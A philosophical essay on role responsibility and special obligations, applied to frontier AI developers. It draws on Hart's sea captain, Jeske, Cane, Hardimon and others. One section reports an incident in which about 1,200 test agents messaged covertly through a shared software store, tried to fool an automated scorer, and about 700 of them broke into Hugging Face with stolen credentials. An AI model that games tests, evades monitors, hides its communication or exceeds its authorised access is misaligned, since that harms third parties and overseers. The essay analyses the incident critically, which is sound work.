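# Role Responsibility and the Special Obligations of Those Who Create Dangerous Capabilities

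## What makes a duty special, and who the question is about

Role responsibility consists of the tasks and duties that come with a position, such as a ship captain's responsibility for the ship's safety. It is one kind of what philosophers call special obligations, which bind only some people because of what those people are, did, promised or took on. Whether making a dangerous technology gives its makers such an obligation is both an ethical and a legal question. It has become pressing for frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, because some of their leaders have said that the technology could cause human extinction.

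Suppose a technology might kill everyone. Its makers know the same facts about the danger as a voter who follows the news, a customer who pays for the product every month and a bystander who has never used it. Do the makers owe more than the others, and if so, why?

A legal version of this question reached the San Francisco Superior Court on 12 November 2026, when four nonprofit groups asked a judge to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026). The groups accuse the companies, under California's unfair competition law, of endangering public health and interfering with the use of property such as computer systems. These charges are fairly ordinary, since companies that had never built an AI model could commit the same wrongs. The complaint draws much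 of its force from the fact that these companies are building the danger themselves and have publicly warned about it. It is much less obvious what those two facts add, morally, to the ordinary charges.

### General duties and special obligations

A general duty, which philosophers often call a natural duty, is one that everyone has towards everyone. Diane Jeske, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Special Obligations*, takes her definition from the political philosopher A. John Simmons, for whom natural duties apply to people "irrespective of status or of acts performed". In her example, you are at a bar and know that someone has slipped poison into the drink of the woman next to you. Jeske classes your duty to warn her as general, although it looks special because it seems to fall on you alone and to concern her alone. Your seat and your knowledge put you in a position to warn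 her, but you must do so because she is a person, and anyone else with the same knowledge in the same seat would have the same duty.

By contrast, if you have promised a friend to remind her, whenever she starts to drink, that she has given up alcohol for Lent, your promise is part of the reason you must speak up. A stranger at the bar who knows about her resolution could remind her just as well, but he has no such obligation.

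The two cases suggest testing whether a duty is special by comparing parties with the same knowledge and ability to see whether one still owes more than the other. For example, two laboratories might have equal staff, money and expertise, but one built an AI model that has escaped its operators' control and the other had nothing to do with it. If both owe the same effort to contain the model, the builder's duty is general, like the duty at the bar. If the builder owes more, the difference must come from having built the model.

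The line is harder to draw than the test suggests. Jeske (2019), in *Notes to Special Obligations*, points out that both kinds of duty fit the same formula. For any person, if she needs aid and I can give it, I must; for any person, if I have promised her something, I must do it. Similarly, "anyone who builds a dangerous machine must guard it" is worded universally but binds only builders. The wording therefore can't show whether a duty is special. On Jeske's view, a defender of special obligations needs an account of what counts as a special relationship, and that account has to exclude "mere causal proximity". This is a problem for a quick argument about AI developers. Much of the intuition that they owe more comes from how close they are to the danger and how much they know about it, and a duty based only on those facts would also apply to anyone else who became as close and knew as much.

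Some philosophers, called reductionists, think that every special obligation is a general one applied to particular circumstances. The underlying principle might be Robert Goodin's duty to protect the vulnerable, or a duty not to betray trust. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, reductionism has become a minority position, mainly because it misdescribes friendship. People help a friend because she is their friend, without consulting a principle about vulnerability. That objection has little force against a reductionist account of developers, because a company's relationship with eight billion strangers is nothing like friendship. A developer's extra burden would be just as heavy if it came from a general rule such as "whoever creates a danger must contain it".

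Jeske's definition of special obligations is also hard to apply to extinction. She defines them as obligations "owed to some subset of persons", but extinction would kill everyone, so a developer would owe any duty concerning it to all human beings. Read literally, the definition would make that duty general, even if only developers had it. In her notes, however, Jeske allows that someone could in principle make a promise to every moral being on the planet and so owe each of them a special obligation.

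The definition in Pettit and Goodin's *The Possibility of Special Duties* (1986) handles the case better because it picks out special duties by who bears them. An agent, whether an individual or a group, has such a duty because of its identity, its ties to others or its past conduct, and the duty is "that agent's alone". A maker's duty about extinction can be special only in this sense. It is still an unusual special duty, because Pettit and Goodin add that special duties prescribe partisan treatment, as when parents put their own children first, and a duty to keep everyone alive favours nobody.

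That oddity changes which objections matter. Jeske, following Samuel Scheffler, sets out two. The distributive objection is that special obligations give extra benefits to insiders, such as friends and compatriots, at the expense of outsiders who may need the help more. It does not apply here, since there are no outsiders. The voluntarist objection, that nobody should acquire extra burdens except by choosing them, does apply. Developers chose to build their models, but they could reasonably dispute that this amounts to choosing the burdens that might come with building them.

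### What everyone already owes

Claims about extra duties need a baseline. Ordinary citizens have at least four duties that bear on dangerous technology: not to harm others without justification, not to expose them to unreasonable risk, to help people in serious need when the cost is small, and to support fair institutions, which John Rawls called a natural duty.

The duty about risk needs definitions, and the philosopher of science Heather Douglas takes hers from the legal philosopher Joel Feinberg. In the definitions she quotes in *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists* (Douglas 2003), a reckless person "knowingly creates an unreasonable risk to self or others", while a negligent person "unknowingly but faultily creates such a risk". Her example is a landowner who sets fire to a field in a dry summer to clear the brush. He is negligent if he never thought about how to control the fire,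 and reckless if he saw that it might spread and lit it anyway without caring. In either case he is responsible for the damage next door. Both definitions require the risk to be unreasonable, so speeding through a city can be justified if the driver is taking an injured person to hospital, but not if he is doing it for fun.

Under this baseline, the voter, the customer and the bystander, none of whom trains a model, owe rather little. The voter can back candidates who would regulate the industry. The customer's subscription pays for a minute share of the next training run, and it is unclear whether so small a contribution counts as endangering anyone. Unlike the person at the bar, the bystander has no secret to pass on, because the warnings are already in the newspapers. Each of them ought to help when they easily can, but for most people the help they can easily give will not achieve much.

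The general duty not to impose unreasonable risks on others requires a good deal of those who create dangerous capabilities. If training a certain model creates an unreasonable risk of killing everyone, whoever trains it breaches the same duty that applies to every driver and every farmer who lights a fire. A critic can say so without any theory of special obligations, which is easy to overlook in arguments about what AI companies owe.

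Special obligations start to matter where general duties of aid fall short. Those duties require only small sacrifices, at least on the modest version set out here, so they don't require a company to spend a large part of its revenue on safety research or keep monitoring an old model for years. They also don't settle who should pay when a developer took a risk that was reasonable at the time but turned out badly. If makers have these responsibilities and equally capable outsiders do not, something about being the maker must explain the difference.

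### Extra duties, more occasions, more blame

People who say that AI developers have "more responsibility" may mean any of three things. They may mean that developers have duties other people lack. They may mean that developers have the same duties as everyone else but have far more occasions to breach them, with far more at stake each time. Or they may mean that developers deserve more blame than other people would for the same failure of duty.

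Douglas defends the idea of more occasions for scientists in general. She finds "no qualitative difference" between a scientist's responsibility to think about consequences and a driver's responsibility to take due care. The "quantitative burden" differs because a scientist can do much more harm, and good, and nearly always works on unfamiliar ground. All moral agents share the duty, she adds, and the power of science only makes it more urgent. Similarly, a person driving a petrol tanker owes other road users the same care as a cyclist does, but has to do much more to provide it. California's legislators took a similar view in a law on frontier AI passed in September 2025. State of California's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) declares that collective safety will depend in part on developers taking due care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks".

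*Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a paper on the duty of states to regulate AI, argues that if designers know they cannot predict a system's effects and proceed in the face of grave risk, their decision "should incur heightened responsibility". Some scholars have suggested the opposite, that designers should bear less responsibility for what an AI system does because nobody can foresee its full capabilities at the design stage. The paper's claim is about blame and does not require an extra duty. It depends on what the designers knew when they went ahead, and would apply equally to a landowner who lit his field knowing that he could not tell which way the wind would turn.

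Philosophers make a standard distinction between duties and blame. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Responsibility* explains that they use "prospective responsibility" for what a person ought to attend to and "retrospective responsibility" for how others should judge the person afterwards. We tend to hold people responsible when they neglect their duties, but having more of one kind of responsibility does not mean having more of the other. A babysitter has duties towards a child that a passer-by lacks, but if she dozes off and the child falls into a pond, she deserves less blame than a passer-by who pushes the child in. If two drivers each take a car with failing brakes onto the road and only one knows about the brakes, that driver is more to blame, though both had the same duty.

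Evidence is hard to interpret when these claims are treated as one. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts on 24 kinds of AI risk, held over three anonymous rounds, with the experts seeing one another's reasons between rounds. The experts assigned the most responsibility for addressing the risks to developers of general-purpose AI and to governance actors such as governments, regulators and standards bodies. They judged users and the general public the most vulnerable. These results don't clearly support special obligations, because the survey defined responsibility as a mixture of who can address a risk, who should, and whose inaction would let the harm happen. A high score may reflect any of these, and none of them concerns who made the technology. Regulators shared the top of the ranking, which suggests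 the experts were thinking at least as much about who has the power to act as about who created the technology. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished four senses of "responsibility", and the survey's definition combines several of them.

### Frontier developers, dangerous capabilities and extinction

California law defines a frontier developer as a person or company that has trained, or begun to train, a frontier model. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. These definitions identify organisations but don't specify how a company's duties divide among its executives, engineers and investors, any of whom might call themselves makers or deny it.

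A dangerous capability is an ability that raises a model's potential to cause mass harm. Saeri and colleagues give examples including deception, manipulation, weapons development, cyberattack and self-proliferation, and note that the harm may come from malicious people, a system whose aims differ from its developers', or a malfunction. Developers use a similar idea in their own rules. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, counted twelve companies with published safety policies. Nine of these set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk and need new safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological or chemical threats. The policies most often cover help with biological weapons, cyberattack and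 the automation of AI research. The concern about automating research is that it would speed up the development of AI, though it injures nobody directly.

None of this amounts to extinction, and figures for AI "catastrophe" usually refer to something smaller. California's legislators set the threshold at more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The experts Saeri and colleagues questioned put the chance of catastrophic harm from dangerous capabilities at 21.5 per cent over five years if organisations and governments take no additional measures. In that study, catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses.

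Extinction came into the debate because many people in the field think AI could cause it. In 2023, hundreds of prominent people signed a statement, reproduced in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a survey the same year, 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an extremely bad outcome such as human extinction, assuming AI comes to outperform people at every task. Participants in a forecasting tournament cited by Saeri and colleagues put the risk of extinction from AI this century at roughly 3 per cent, whereas a safety lead at Anthropic, according to *Who Can Say No?* (2026), puts it above 10 per cent within a decade.

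These figures are opinions, and there are no past cases to check them against. Even the lower figure, 3 per cent, is large for a risk of this kind. A 3 per cent chance of losing all eight billion people amounts to 240 million deaths on average. People disagree about whether the benefits of AI could justify such a risk. Driving offers a simpler case. A driver who knowingly ran a 3 per cent risk of killing one pedestrian to save a few minutes would be reckless by Feinberg's definition.

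## Four senses in which a maker can be responsible

H. L. A. Hart introduced his four senses of "responsibility" in *Punishment and Responsibility* (1968) with a story about a sea captain. As captain, he was responsible for the safety of everyone on board. On his last voyage he got drunk every night, and he was responsible for the loss of the ship and its passengers. He was rumoured to be insane, but the doctors thought he was responsible for his actions. He always insisted that the winter storms were responsible. A criminal court held him responsible for negligence, and a civil court held him responsible for the lost lives and property. He survived, and Hart adds that he is morally responsible for many deaths.

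The story is easy to follow, although the word changes its meaning almost every time it appears. Hart wrote eight essays on responsibility and attempted a full classification of its meanings only in the last, according to *Hart's Senses of 'Responsibility'* (Boxer, 2014).

### The captain's four responsibilities

The captain's role responsibility came with his post, which we can test by imagining someone else in it. If the owners had dismissed him in port and hired someone else, the new captain would have owed the passengers the same care. These duties existed before anything went wrong and would have existed even if the ship had arrived safely.

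Causal responsibility means having brought the outcome about. The usual test is whether the ship would still have sunk without a given factor. This fails if the storm would have sunk even a well-run ship and the captain would have wrecked the ship even in calm weather, because removing either factor alone changes nothing. *Unravelling responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) uses a test from legal theory that handles such cases, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that together suffice for the outcome. A drunken captain, a rocky coast and ordinary weather would be enough for a wreck, but the coast and weather alone would not, so the drunkenness is a cause. By the same test, the storm is also a cause.

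Liability responsibility means being properly open to blame, punishment or a demand for compensation. It concerns what other people may now do to the captain or require of him. Gardner (2008) explains in *Hart and Feinberg on Responsibility* that Hart distinguished it from the penalty itself. A person is responsible in this sense if he meets certain conditions for liability, mostly psychological ones, assuming the remaining conditions hold. A court could therefore agree that the captain was responsible and still have to decide what he should pay.

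Capacity responsibility is the mental ability to understand what law or morality requires, deliberate about it and act on the decision. Lacey (2015), in *Responsibility without consciousness*, traces the idea back to Aristotle and divides it into a cognitive part, grasping the relevant considerations, and a volitional part, directing one's own behaviour. We can test for it by examining the person instead of the voyage, which is why the story includes doctors. The captain may have been too drunk to think by the time the ship went down, but he had the capacity when he opened the bottle. On Hart's account, as Greenberg describes it in *What does it say about me*, we can hold people responsible for negligence because they had the mental capacities to do what the law required.

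In arguments about technology, "capacity" usually means the power to affect events, but Hart means the mental ability to understand what one ought to do and to act on that understanding. A passenger locked in his cabin has this ability even though he cannot save the ship, and a three-year-old at the wheel has almost none of it despite having a great deal of power over the ship. People who say that AI companies have the capacity to prevent a catastrophe are thinking of money, expertise and control over the models. Those may well give the companies duties, but they are different from the mental capacity the doctors were assessing in the captain.

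### Where the inferences fail

The storm helped to sink the ship, but nobody can blame it. People can also cause harm without being to blame, as when a driver has a heart attack and runs through a stop sign. Deborah Johnson, in *Responsibility: Anglo-American Perspectives*, gives three conditions that a blameworthy person typically meets: she could understand and control her conduct, she did something she was not supposed to do, and her conduct caused the harm. The storm meets only the third condition, and the driver fails the first because she has lost control when she runs through the sign.

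A person whose role makes her responsible for something does not necessarily cause what happens to it. Suppose a sober captain goes to bed at the end of her watch and leaves the ship to a qualified mate, who misreads the chart and runs it aground. She was responsible for the ship's safety throughout, even though the mate made the error. The owners will still want an explanation from her, and they may conclude that she did everything her post required. If she had known that the mate could not read charts, she would be at fault for leaving him in charge, and her decision would be one of the causes of the wreck.

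Liability does not imply fault either. Gardner gives the example of an insurer who has to pay for storm damage to a house, although nobody has done wrong. Hart would treat this as a role responsibility too, because the insurer took on the duty to pay as part of its job. Strict liability, a duty to pay for harm one's activity causes even if one took reasonable care, is a more useful example for makers. Johnson says that it applies to someone with no causal connection to the event, but this is too loose, because strict liability normally requires proof of causation, though not of fault. In her own example, a company made the defective product that hurt somebody, even though it had taken every precaution.

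Finally, capacity makes someone able to have duties, but it doesn't determine which duties she has. Every sober adult on the captain's ship could understand and follow rules, but none of them had to navigate. Losing the capacity doesn't abolish the post either. If a captain has a stroke in mid-ocean, somebody must still look after the ship, though it would be absurd to blame the captain for not doing so.

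These senses are still connected in weaker ways. Porter and colleagues argue that an agent must be a cause of an outcome before it can be legally liable or morally responsible for it, and that liability also requires a legal duty. The insurer is an exception, and employers who must pay for wrongs their employees commit are at least a difficult case. But neither condition is sufficient, and Porter and colleagues warn that people often blame the nearest cause, or the nearest person with a relevant job. In 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but engineering failures were also well documented. Prosecutors did not charge the company's self-driving unit, and the driver alone bore criminal liability.

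### How the senses connect

Hart's story uses more senses of "responsible" than he lists. It also describes the captain's character, saying that he behaved irresponsibly and was not a responsible person. In *A Structured Taxonomy of Responsibility Concepts*, the philosopher Nicole Vincent makes this a separate category, virtue responsibility. She also adds outcome responsibility, which covers particular events that we blame on someone, as we blame the wreck on the captain. (The legal philosopher Tony Honoré uses the same term more broadly, for owning the results of one's acts, good and bad, with or without fault.) These two additions bring Hart's four senses to six.

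More importantly, she explains how the six depend on one another. A person's capacities affect which roles they can properly have and whether we should treat an event as their doing. Their role and causal contribution together determine which outcomes they are responsible for. Those outcomes, along with their character, determine what burdens others may place on them. In the captain's case, the doctors' verdict comes first, then his duties and his drinking, then the wreck, and finally the prison sentence.

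On this account, the argument "they built it, so they must answer for it" is missing a premise. Every outcome has many causes, and Vincent holds that we need a reason to single one out, which a duty provides. A shipwreck could not happen without a ship, but the captain is responsible for the wreck, not the shipbuilder, because it was the captain's job to keep the ship off the rocks. A critic of AI developers who accepts this account therefore has to say what duty the developers had, since pointing out that they made the technology doesn't establish one.

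Vincent also thinks that people have to set standards for what a role requires, which incapacities excuse, and what burdens are fair. Two people could agree on every fact about an AI company and still disagree about its responsibility because they apply different standards. Such disagreements are likely to be common, since AI developers have very little of the established custom that ship captains have built up over centuries. The place she gives to character is more doubtful, at least for compensation, because a drowned passenger's family loses as much whether the captain was a bad man or a conscientious one who failed once.

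The legal scholar Peter Cane argues in *Role Responsibility* (2016) that responsibility in public institutional roles rests on authority and power, not on physical or mental capacity. If a minister's department loses the tax records of a million people, she has to answer to parliament because the department acts under her authority, even if she never saw the system that failed and could not have understood it. Cane also splits Hart's liability responsibility into attribution, accountability and liability, which roughly mean treating an act as belonging to the office, having to give an account of it, and bearing the consequences. The minister may have to account for the loss without bearing the consequences.

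AI companies are not public institutions, so Cane's argument does not apply to them directly, but it fits the position of their chief executives rather well. A chief executive can commit thousands of staff and enormous computing power to a project whose technical details she could not check herself, and it would be strange if her ignorance reduced what she had to answer for. But she has been given authority over her employees, not over the public whom the project might endanger, so the analogy with a minister supports duties within the company more easily than a duty to everyone outside it.

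### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. (An agent here is an AI system that carries out a long task on its own, using tools such as a command line.) OpenAI let three outside researchers, two from METR and one from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, examine the agents' messages and written reasoning. The three reported their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026).

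The agents were taking a cybersecurity test called ExploitGym. Each had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and retrieve a piece of data, the "flag", as proof. The test's builders estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets cannot be broken into through the specified flaw. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI's models also concluded that some tasks were impossible, and that this appears to have motivated the cheating.

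OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they could all install software through a shared internal store called Artifactory. On 8 July some began leaving one another messages there as directory names, and in all about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Within hours they had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task, but they did not rely on this method because they had inferred from a published paper that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. Much of their later activity was aimed at finding out how this scorer worked and how to fool it. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI never ran such a check. On 10 July one agent found working Hugging Face credentials exposed on the internet. The next day agents ran their own code on Hugging Face's servers and spread through its systems. About 700 agents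 took part before Hugging Face shut out the last of them on 13 July.

#### Who caused it and whose job it was to prevent it

By the criterion that Porter and colleagues use, the intrusion had many causes. OpenAI trained the models and launched tens of thousands of agents. The builders of the agents' test had unintentionally included impossible tasks. Somebody left credentials where an agent could find them, and a weakness in Hugging Face's software allowed a malicious dataset to expose files on its servers. The agents broke in. Removing any of these causes might have prevented the intrusion or changed its course. Being a cause does not by itself establish blame, since Hugging Face contributed to the intrusion in this sense and was also its victim.

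Considering roles narrows the list of responsible parties. OpenAI chose the test, ran it on its own computers and decided what the agents could reach, so containing them was its job. Hugging Face was responsible for the security of its servers, but it had no part in the test and no reason to expect 700 intruders from it. The agents also had something resembling roles. They were instructed to use only the specified flaw, and they assigned one another work and had conventions for pausing or vetoing it. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments while it was active. Porter and colleagues would call these tasks rather than duties, because they hold that AI systems are neither legal persons nor moral agents.

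OpenAI had the containment role because it was running the test. A university that licensed the same models and ran the same test on its own machines would have had that role, even though it had not made the models. Because OpenAI was both maker and operator, we cannot tell from the July intrusion whether makers have special obligations. We would need to know what OpenAI would have owed if the university had been in charge.

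#### Who has to answer for it

A company can fail to contain its agents without being at fault, just as a careful captain can lose a ship. What happened in the days before the intrusion bears on whether OpenAI was at fault. On 26 June, agents gained full administrator access to Artifactory, where they were already leaving one another messages. On 4 July, their activity caused an outage. OpenAI paused some evaluations, worked on the flaw that had given the agents that access, replaced Artifactory with a fresh copy and approved a restart on 7 July. Agents were exchanging messages through Artifactory again less than a day after the new runs began.

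In OpenAI's defence, the contents list of its technical report describes the flaw that let the agents out as separate and previously unknown, and a company cannot repair a flaw it does not know about. But the agents needed only the permissions required to install software to set up their main message board, and Artifactory was not designed to stop its users from communicating. After the outage, a careful operator might have asked whether both the channel and the administrator access were closed. Wijk and colleagues did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, which were outside the agreed scope, so their findings raise the question of negligence without settling it.

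Under Cane's distinctions, attribution is fairly easy because the agents were running on OpenAI's behalf, and their conduct belongs to its test even though it broke the test's rules. OpenAI has also given some account of itself. It announced on 21 July that its Safety and Security Committee would oversee a review (OpenAI 2026), and it later published the technical report. But it set the dates and agreed the questions for the outside investigation, and it could redact non-public information, though Wijk and colleagues say they disclosed any other removals important to their conclusions. Liability is a matter for the courts.

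#### Can a company be to blame?

Blame requires capacity, which doctors cannot examine in a company as they can in a person. In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, the philosopher Philip Pettit argues that corporations are fit to be held responsible for what they do because they are conversable agents, meaning roughly that others can reason with them and hold them to their word. In earlier work, he and Christian List set three conditions for a group to be fit to be held responsible. It must face a morally significant choice, be able to understand and judge the options, and have control over which one it takes.

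The decision of 7 July seems to meet all three. Restarting the test put other people's systems at some risk. OpenAI knew about the outage and had spent days investigating it, and it could have waited. This can be true of the company even if no single employee had all the relevant information.

Sceptics reply that the argument works at best for small groups inside a company, such as a board that deliberates and votes, and not for the whole corporation with its thousands of staff. If they are right, "OpenAI is to blame" is shorthand for a claim about certain people, and somebody has to find out who they were. Porter and colleagues take a position in between, treating institutions as moral agents but only because their human members are. The dispute affects whether the company is still to blame after the people who approved the restart have left. It matters much less for demands for compensation,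 since the law already treats companies as persons who can be sued.

#### Can an AI agent be to blame?

Porter and colleagues think AI systems are not responsible in this sense because they do not act voluntarily, since they cannot choose not to act as they do. The agents' written reasoning makes this less obvious. Hart's criterion was the ability to understand rules, deliberate about them and conform to them. In many of the transcripts, the agents state that the attack was outside the task, and one notes that the user had authorised access to the target server only. Another agent describes an attack on Hugging Face as malicious and takes no part in it. A third mentions ethical risks in its reasoning and then refrains from rebooting or deleting Hugging Face's machines, but goes on using stolen credentials. If a human burglar had written such passages in a diary, a prosecutor could use them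 as evidence that the burglar understood the rules.

A model trained on human writing can produce the sentences of a person weighing up a decision whether or not anything like that is happening inside it. One agent's abstention shows that the model could produce a refusal in some circumstances, but not that an agent which joined the attack could have refused. Of the 533 agents that had been on the message board for at least four hours before the attack, over 90 per cent joined. It is also uncertain how common these misgivings were, because Wijk and colleagues checked for awareness of wrongdoing in samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and relied heavily on analysis by GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that accounted for about 5 per cent of the attackers.

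Gardner thinks Hart was wrong to treat capacity as a mere set of psychological characteristics. He gives most weight to the ability to explain oneself as a rational being, by offering a justification or an excuse, and this requires being guided by reasons as well as citing them. The agents did cite reasons. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test to get information for the others, and explained why in their transcripts. But transcripts alone cannot establish whether those reasons guided the behaviour or merely accompanied it.

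It is also unclear who the culprit would be. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI did not intend to release. The blame might fall on each of several hundred runs, most of which had ended by the time anyone investigated, or on the model, whose copies behaved differently. OpenAI has since deactivated and encrypted the model and restricted access to it, which is a sensible way to treat something dangerous whether or not it can be blamed.

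Some philosophers worry that harms like this one fall into a responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. Here the gap looks small, because OpenAI had the job of containing the agents and already had a warning in the outage. The company would be no less to blame if the agents turned out to have the capacity Hart describes. Similarly, a captain who puts a reckless mate in charge a week after seeing him damage the ship is still to blame, even though the mate is a competent adult.

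## Duties that come from a role or a public commitment

In July 2026 OpenAI had the job of containing its agents because it was running the test. Developers may also have a role that comes with making frontier models and continues when no test is under way. This role would explain why they owe more than an outsider with equal staff and money, if roles can create moral duties and "frontier developer" is such a role.

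### How a role can create a duty

The philosopher Michael Hardimon argued in *Role Obligations* (1994) that much of morality comes from roles such as sister, citizen and bus driver. He defined a role obligation as a moral requirement that attaches to an institutional role. The role's function determines what is required, and the role itself makes the requirement binding. For example, a bus driver must not drive when exhausted because her function is to carry passengers safely, and on Hardimon's view this duty binds her because she is their driver. He considered role obligations central to morality, but according to the paper's abstract on PhilPeople, he denied that roles determine everything people ought to do or that the duties of a role are always obvious.

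Hardimon criticised what he called the standard view, on which people acquire a job's duties by signing on for the job, and duties that nobody signed on for, such as a sister's, are doubtful. He thought this view distorted morality and overlooked identification with the role, which he considered vital even in paid work. A nurse who thinks of herself as a nurse takes a patient's pain as a reason to act without consulting her contract. *Identification, Meaning, and the Normativity of Social Roles* similarly argues that people who identify with a role have a weighty reason to keep its duties, because in doing so they realise the goods of meaning and self-determination.

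A. John Simmons (2000), in *External Justifications and Institutional Roles*, replies that the standard view is true if stated more carefully. An institution can write anything into a job description, but for Simmons the description obliges someone only if she has consented to it or if a moral principle from outside the institution supports it. The bus driver agreed to do the job, and exhausted drivers kill people. It is hard to see what "because she is their driver" adds to those two reasons. Identifying with a role doesn't obviously create an obligation to others either. A man who sincerely regards himself as his street's protector may have a reason to patrol it every night, but his neighbours can't complain if he doesn't.

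Sophia Moreau argues in *Morality and Role Obligations* that roles bind in different ways. Some make a vague general duty precise, as a tax system turns the duty to help others into a definite sum. Others create a new duty by giving one person power over others. Her example is an army officer who alone knows the mission and the terrain, and whose soldiers must obey her. The officer has to take more care of their safety than a stranger would, and she can't hand the duty to a better-placed observer. Moreau argues that this holds whether or not the army is just. She also thinks that the stories a community tells about its members can create duties, though she accepts that some readers will regard this as magic. For example, women in many Indigenous communities are born into the role of keeping the water pure.

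Stephanie Collins's *Role Obligations to Alter Role Obligations* is about roles inside organisations, which she defines as structured groups of more than 150 people. She separates the fundamental demands of a role, which follow from the organisation's essential purpose, from the demands that managers and colleagues impose. A bank exists to provide satisfactory financial services, so an adviser's fundamental task is to give sound advice. If her managers press her to sell risky investments to people who should not buy them, her role gives her a duty to challenge her managers, for example by complaining to a superior or, in an extreme case, going to the press. Collins calls such duties derived demands, because the adviser derives them from the bank's purpose and her own circumstances and does not need to be told about them.

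### The torturer

Suppose a secret police force employs a man to torture prisoners. The post has a title, a salary and a function, so it seems to fit Hardimon's definition, but it would be absurd to conclude that he has a moral duty to torture well. Hardimon avoids this conclusion by requiring that a role be one people could accept on reflection. This gives the right answer, but whether a role creates duties now depends mostly on the standard people use when they reflect, and that standard looks much like Simmons's outside principle.

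Simmons has less trouble with the case. The torturer consented, but consenting to do something terrible does not make it permissible. Discussing Simmons in *Authority, Plurality, and Anarchist Scepticism*, Allyn Fives observes that conflicting reasons can defeat even voluntary obligations, such as an obligation to an unjust regime. "Defeat" may be too weak a word here, since it suggests that the torturer had a real obligation, yet if he resigned he would not owe his employer an apology for failing to extract confessions.

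On Moreau's account, a moral obligation has to be consistent with treating everyone's life as equally valuable, so a duty to torture has no moral weight. But the torturer also has power over the prisoner, and this may give him duties towards her even though he should never have had that power. Moreau says that an officer who decides to stop fighting an unjust war must still lead her soldiers to safety, leave them supplies if she can and explain her decision. By the same reasoning, a torturer who quits can't leave a prisoner chained up without water.

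On Collins's account, the obligations of his role depend on who employs him. If he works for an ordinary police force whose purpose is to protect the public, his role requires him to refuse and perhaps to expose the practice. If he works for a death squad that is incapable of moral reasoning, his role gives him no obligations. This distinction can be hard to apply because, as Collins admits, an organisation's purpose will often be highly contestable. For example, a police force that has tortured people for thirty years may have lost most of its original purpose.

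All four accounts therefore give grounds to condemn the torture, but Moreau's explains the most about what he owes afterwards. This bears on AI because many critics think building frontier models is itself wrong. If they are right, a developer can't defend itself by saying it was doing its job, but it may still owe people a good deal because of the power it has acquired over them.

### Whether "frontier developer" is a role

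Frontier developers, unlike ship captains, have mostly defined their own roles. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI gave its mission as ensuring that artificial general intelligence, meaning highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. An investor might say that the company's function is to sell a useful product. The first description might give the company a duty to stop building models, whereas the second would give it a duty to keep the service running. We can't use Hardimon's definition to determine what developers owe until somebody settles which description is correct, and it is not clear why developers should be the ones to settle it.

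Custom does not settle what AI developers owe either. *All Together Now* defends the view that socially recognised roles bind their occupants by default, unless the norms attached to them are morally objectionable. Even this view, which gives roles about as much authority as a theory can, puts two limits on what custom can require. People must be able to see whether others are complying, and the situation must come up often enough for expectations to form. Conventions therefore cannot adapt duties to people "beset by science-fiction scenarios". The customs between hosts and guests developed over thousands of years, but no custom covers what a company owes after training a model that might escape its control. The public also can't see most of what happens in a developer's internal tests, so it could not enforce such a custom if there were one.

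People who appoint themselves to a role can take on duties without gaining authority. Suppose the traffic lights fail at a busy junction and a passer-by steps into the road to direct the cars. Nobody gave him the job, and he can't fine a driver who ignores him. But once drivers are relying on his signals, he must not wave two streams of traffic forward at once or leave while cars are crossing. A company that says it is building dangerous AI in order to guide humanity safely through its arrival is in a similar position, and it can't cite its self-appointed role as permission to put other people at risk. Critics would add that, unlike the passer-by, the developers created the danger they offer to manage.

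Proper offices often change what their holders may consider. Hamish Russell (2025), in *Balancing, Shielding, Filtering*, describes how Canada's nuclear safety regulator kept a reactor at Chalk River, Ontario, shut in November 2007 because its cooling pumps lacked earthquake-safe emergency generators. The reactor was one of a handful in the world that made isotopes for medical scans and cancer treatment, and hospitals began to run short. The regulator's president, Linda Keen, put the risk of a major failure at one in a thousand, a thousand times the level allowed by international standards. She maintained that her office did not allow her to consider the isotope supply. Parliament, which could consider it, overruled her. Russell thinks both acted properly, because elected legislators were there to weigh the considerations that Keen had to ignore.

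Nobody has divided the work this way for frontier AI. A developer estimates its own model's dangers and benefits, decides whether to go ahead and collects the revenue, so it can't tell a critic, as Keen could, that weighing the other considerations is someone else's job. Russell also holds that only a legitimate role can restrict the reasons its occupant must consider. The role need not be particularly good, and he is willing to treat even a tobacco lobbyist's as legitimate because lobbying is legal in a democracy. Developers could claim legitimacy on the same basis, but this would not give them a mandate as narrow as Keen's.

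Developers' critics can draw a better argument from Moreau's officer. People outside an AI company can't inspect its models or opt out of the danger, so they depend on the company's care somewhat as the soldiers depend on their officer's. The analogy is incomplete, because an army gives the officer her power and orders the soldiers to obey her. If power alone creates the duty, a thief who stole a dangerous model would have the duty too. Being a developer would then be the usual way to acquire the power, not the source of the duty.

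### Roles made by law

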